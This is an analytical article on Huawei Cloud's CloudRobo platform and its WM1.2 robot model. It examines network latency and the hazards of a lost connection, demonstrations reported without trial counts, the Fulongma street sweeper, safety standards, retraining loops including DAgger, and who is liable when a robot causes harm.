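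The platform has a library of data, models and simulated scenes for training, and developers can choose between CPUs, GPUs and NPUs, according to the STAR Market Daily. A data generator varies the positions, textures and lighting in recorded tasks. Huawei Cloud claimed in September 2025 that this could multiply a dataset more than a thousandfold and that robots using the platform performed tasks with over 90% accuracy. Huanqiu also reports a success rate of over 90% for sorting at a Shanghai robotics centre that trained on real and generated data. Its report doesn't give the number of trials for either 90% figure, and both figures are more than a year older than WM1.2.

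To connect the arm, the developer registers it on the platform, downloads a file with its settings and security certificate, and starts a program on a nearby computer. The manual lists six supported robots, including industrial arms from Universal Robots and Flexiv and a four-legged robot, the Q25. For other robots, it suggests that an AI coding agent write the connecting software, starting from a short working program and three safe movements. The agent's mistakes could cause a collision, so the developer should first turn on a mode that prints the commands without moving the robot. Once the arm is connected, the developer starts a model in the cloud and types the instruction.

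### When the network is slow or fails

The R2C (robot-to-cloud) protocol carries observations to the model and actions back to the robot. By September 2025, according to Huanqiu, Huawei Cloud was developing it with 20 companies and institutions, and three related national standards had been approved as projects, an early stage in their development.

Zhang, then Huawei Cloud's chief executive, argued that running the model in the cloud frees robots from limits on size, power and cost. According to the manual, the computer beside the robot needs only a six-core processor, 16 gigabytes of memory and integrated graphics. But the robot then depends on the network. Two cameras, each recording 30 frames a second at 640 by 480 pixels, produce about 55 megabytes of raw images per second, so the software compresses them.

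Let *D* be the delay between an observation and the arrival of the actions based on it, including compression, transfer in both directions and the model's computation. The arm can use one chunk while it waits for the next, so with *H* commands per chunk and *f* commands per second, it moves without pausing if

*D* < *H* / *f*

A chunk of 100 commands at 30 per second lasts 3.3 seconds, so a one-second delay leaves plenty of time. But the new commands would start from a scene that is one second old, so the controller should skip the first 30, because their time has already passed. The manual doesn't state whether the software does this.

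Long chunks help with a slow network but make a broken connection more dangerous. The UR5e, an arm made by Universal Robots, has a default speed limit of 0.25 metres per second. If the connection failed at the start of a 3.3-second chunk, the arm could travel up to 0.83 metres on old commands, even if somebody had put a hand in its way.

After the chunk is cut short, the robot still needs a safe response, which depends on its type. An arm can usually hold its position. A wheeled robot that receives speed commands has to brake, because repeating the last command would keep it rolling. A legged robot that freezes mid-step may fall over.

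The manual doesn't define a standard response to a lost connection. It tells developers who connect a new robot to add a safety fallback themselves, after the joints, cameras and gripper are working. The limits it defines apply to the length of a task, which by default ends after 100 runs of the model or 10 minutes. These limits are set in the cloud model's configuration, so a robot still needs its own timer to detect when commands stop arriving. For the UR5e, the manual also mentions the emergency stop on the arm's handheld controller and a key on the computer, but someone has to be there to press them.

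Running the model beside the robot would remove the dependence on the network. The manual requires an Nvidia graphics card with at least 8 gigabytes of memory for this setup. WM1.2's package is for Ascend, so developers would have to port the model first.

### The demonstrations of 16 November

At the launch, Huawei Cloud showed robots running WM1.2 in three settings. Zhidongxi reports that they did continuous industrial handling, removed burrs from bearings, and stocked shelves and put gifts in a cabinet in an unstaffed shop. The launch reports don't give the number of trials, success rate, speed or amount of human help for any setting. Zhidongxi also doesn't say whether the robots performed live or in recorded video.

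The most useful missing figure for continuous handling is how often a person has to step in. A robot that makes 300 moves an hour and succeeds 99% of the time needs help three times an hour. At 88.98%, WM1.2's average success rate in simulation on RoboTwin, it would need help about 33 times an hour.

The bearing task is the most demanding of the three. A burr is a thin ridge of metal left by machining, often only a fraction of a millimetre high, which is smaller than the error of many depth cameras. The robot has to press hard enough to remove the burr without scratching the bearing, but the signals Zhidongxi lists for WM1.2 don't include force or touch. A force-controlled tool may therefore have removed the burrs while WM1.2 guided it into place. A factory judging the result would need to know how many burrs remained and how many bearings the robot damaged.

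The difficulty of the shop task depends on how many different products the robot handled and whether it had trained on those products and that shelf. The reports don't include these details either.

Even a flawless demonstration says little about reliability if it is short. After *n* successes in a row, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

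At 95% confidence, ten successes in a row show only that a robot fails less than 26% of the time. Showing that it fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 successes in a row.

### The Fulongma street sweeper

A better test would be to run the model on a robot that customers pay for and use every day. The closest candidate is the street sweeper that Huawei Cloud is developing with Fulongma.

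On 17 September, Fulongma announced a three-year, 200-million-yuan self-driving contract with Huawei Cloud. The contract covers three vehicle platforms in the 3-tonne and 6-tonne classes, for sweeping and for combined washing and sweeping, according to Huang Bowen (黄博文, 2026) in *独家牵手华为云计算！603686拟投2亿元，卡位无人环卫蓝海*.

Fulongma's commitment, at an average of 67 million yuan a year, would equal about a third of its annual profit if the company kept earning at the rate of the first half of 2026, when its net profit was 101 million yuan.

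Presales of a "next-generation" cleaning robot began on 16 November, two months after the contract, but the companies had signed a framework agreement in December 2025. Fulongma's account of the signing, *福龙马与华为云正式签订环卫领域深度合作开发合同* (2026), mentions almost a year of joint development and testing. The presale announcement doesn't give a price, a weight or the number of orders, so it is unclear whether the robot is one of the vehicles in the contract or a separate product from another agreement the companies signed on 12 September, which covers vehicles and robots.

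The companies planned to launch the robot in Shanghai in December. No report of the launch had appeared by 5 December, so it had probably not happened yet.

The sweeping robot announced by Huawei Cloud and Fulongma probably doesn't use WM1.2. DoNews's *华为云携手福龙马官宣新一代清扫机器人启动预售，以物理AI重塑环卫具身智能* (2026), the fullest version of the announcement, lists what Huawei Cloud supplies: self-driving development tools, a perception model, a planning model, a platform for running AI agents, and Ascend computing. It also says the robot uses "a world model" to predict changes in its surroundings, but doesn't name the model. ifeng Tech reported the robot's presale and the release of WM1.2 in the same article, so readers could easily assume the two are connected.

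The components on the list are for driving, while WM1.2's benchmarks and demonstrations involve handling objects. Huawei Cloud says WM1.2 also suits wheeled robots, so engineers could have adapted it for the sweeper. But the company announced the model and the sweeper on the same day without saying that the sweeper uses WM1.2, though it had good reason to mention that its new model was already in a commercial product. Unless it confirms that the sweeper uses WM1.2, the sweeper's success would be evidence for CloudRobo and Huawei Cloud's engineering, but not for WM1.2.

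The sweeper also seems to depend less on the network than the arm in the manual does. The contract covers software and hardware both on the vehicle and in the cloud, and Fulongma lists remote supervision and software updates among the uses of the cloud. The sweeper therefore probably computes its driving decisions on board. This is safer, since a sweeper travelling at 10 kilometres an hour covers 2.8 metres during each second of delay.

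The presale announcement claims that the robot can handle bad weather and sudden obstacles, but includes no test results. Yutong Heavy Industries, a rival, and the self-driving company WeRide launched a driverless sweeper in March 2026 and took 150 orders at the event. Huang reports that Yutong's driverless cleaning vehicles have already covered more than a million kilometres in Beijing, Guangzhou and other cities. To judge whether the vehicles are safe, a buyer would also need to know how many collisions and human interventions occurred. Fulongma and Huawei Cloud will need to publish similar figures before anyone can compare the two systems.

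### Safety functions

According to Zhidongxi, CloudRobo's safety functions include risk detection, autonomous recovery, task orchestration, and coordination between the robot, nearby computers and the cloud. The report only names these functions. Going by the usual meanings of the terms, risk detection on a sweeper might mean noticing a child stepping off the kerb, and recovery might mean backing away from a pothole. Task orchestration could pause one job while the robot deals with something more urgent.

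Huawei Cloud says they secure a safety baseline for robots, but the launch reports don't cite a test, an error rate or a standard to support this. Suitable standards include ISO 10218, which sets safety requirements for industrial robots, and ISO 13849, which covers how reliably functions such as an emergency stop have to work. For sweepers, China recently approved an industry specification for cleaning robots, whose drafting Fulongma's rival Infore led, according to Huang. The accounts of WM1.2, CloudRobo and the sweeper don't mention compliance with any of these. R2C's planned national standards cover data collection, data generation and the communication interface, but not safety.

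A learned risk detector can fail in the same unfamiliar scenes as the robot's policy, so industrial robots often have a separate, simpler safeguard, such as a laser scanner that stops the machine when anything comes too close. Buyers would need to know whether a robot running WM1.2 has such a safeguard and whether it works without a network connection.

### The "RSI" loop

Huawei Cloud also says that robots on the platform can keep learning from their work. Zhidongxi calls this an "RSI" architecture without saying what the letters stand for. They probably stand for recursive self-improvement, the usual meaning in AI. The term normally describes an AI system that gets better at improving AI systems, including itself.

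Zhidongxi's report describes a more ordinary loop. Robots send back data from their work, software scores the results, reinforcement learning on real robots improves the policy, and the new policy goes back to the robots. The policy may get better with each round, but nothing in the description suggests that the training method does too.

A Huawei Cloud guide to data collection describes a related method, **DAgger** (dataset aggregation), for improving a policy that runs in the cloud while the robot connects through R2C. The robot tries the task with its current policy, and a person supplies the correct actions, often by taking over when something goes wrong. The developer adds these corrections to the training data and retrains the policy.

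DAgger addresses a weakness of learning only from good demonstrations. If the arm drifts slightly to one side of the cup, its camera captures a view that no demonstration contains, so its next movement is likely to be worse. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length, so a task ten times as long can have a hundred times as many. DAgger can reduce this to about ten times as many because its data also shows how to recover from mistakes.

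The guide's example collects 30 attempts at putting a pen in a cup. Each lasts at most 1,000 steps at 30 steps per second, so the total is no more than 17 minutes. This is good evidence that developers can correct a policy on CloudRobo, but it doesn't show that a fleet can retrain itself. The launch reports don't include success rates on the same tasks before and after several rounds of retraining, or the hours of human help, which would be evidence that it can.

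Retraining can also make a robot worse. A policy that learns to sweep faster may raise its average score but pass too close to parked bicycles. Huawei Cloud says the platform can keep more than 1,000 robots connected and update models of several gigabytes within minutes, so a bad update could reach a whole fleet before anyone notices. Operators can limit the damage by trying each new version on a few robots first and keeping the old one ready to restore.

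### Partners and customers

According to TMTPost, Huawei Cloud leaves making robot bodies to partners and aims to turn any connected machine into an intelligent agent. Its partners include Fulongma, Yijiahe, Topstar and Youibot, and their work with Huawei Cloud covers power-line and substation inspection and industrial handling. Fulongma remains the equipment maker, although the title of Gasgoo's *Huawei Increases Investment in Embodied Intelligence, Enters Cleaning Robot Business* (2026) could suggest that Huawei is.

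The policy makes commercial sense because robot makers are more likely to buy from a supplier that doesn't compete with them, and Huawei Cloud can sell the same platform to many of them. But it divides responsibility for safety. In *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）：生态治理* (2026), Chen Wenhao, Yuan Shuyi and Li Shi of the law firm Han Kun warn that a company's precautions can fail because of somebody else's interface, model update or settings. They recommend establishing who chooses the model, who sets the robot's permissions, who can update or stop it remotely, and who holds the records needed to reconstruct a failure.

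If a sweeper hits a parked car, liability could fall on Fulongma, Huawei Cloud or the company that operates it. A remote update from Huawei Cloud might have changed how the sweeper drives, or the operator might have ignored a worn brake. The companies should settle liability by contract before the robots reach the street, but the published summaries don't cover it.

Huawei Cloud's adoption figures are self-reported and count customers rather than working robots. The company claims that 80% of Chinese embodied-AI companies have chosen Ascend Cloud and that the service covers almost all of the leading universities, The Paper reported. The reports don't define "chosen" or list the companies. Wu said that CloudRobo has more than 16,500 developers, an average of roughly 970 a month since the platform's launch. That total could include people who registered once and never connected a robot. Both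 figures date from the day Huawei Cloud presented WM1.2, so neither measures how many people use the model.

The company supports each approved project with up to 1 million yuan, which would pay for about 11 processors running all year at the earlier example price of 10 yuan per processor-hour. That could cover a good deal of post-training, but the team would still have to pay for the robot and its testers.
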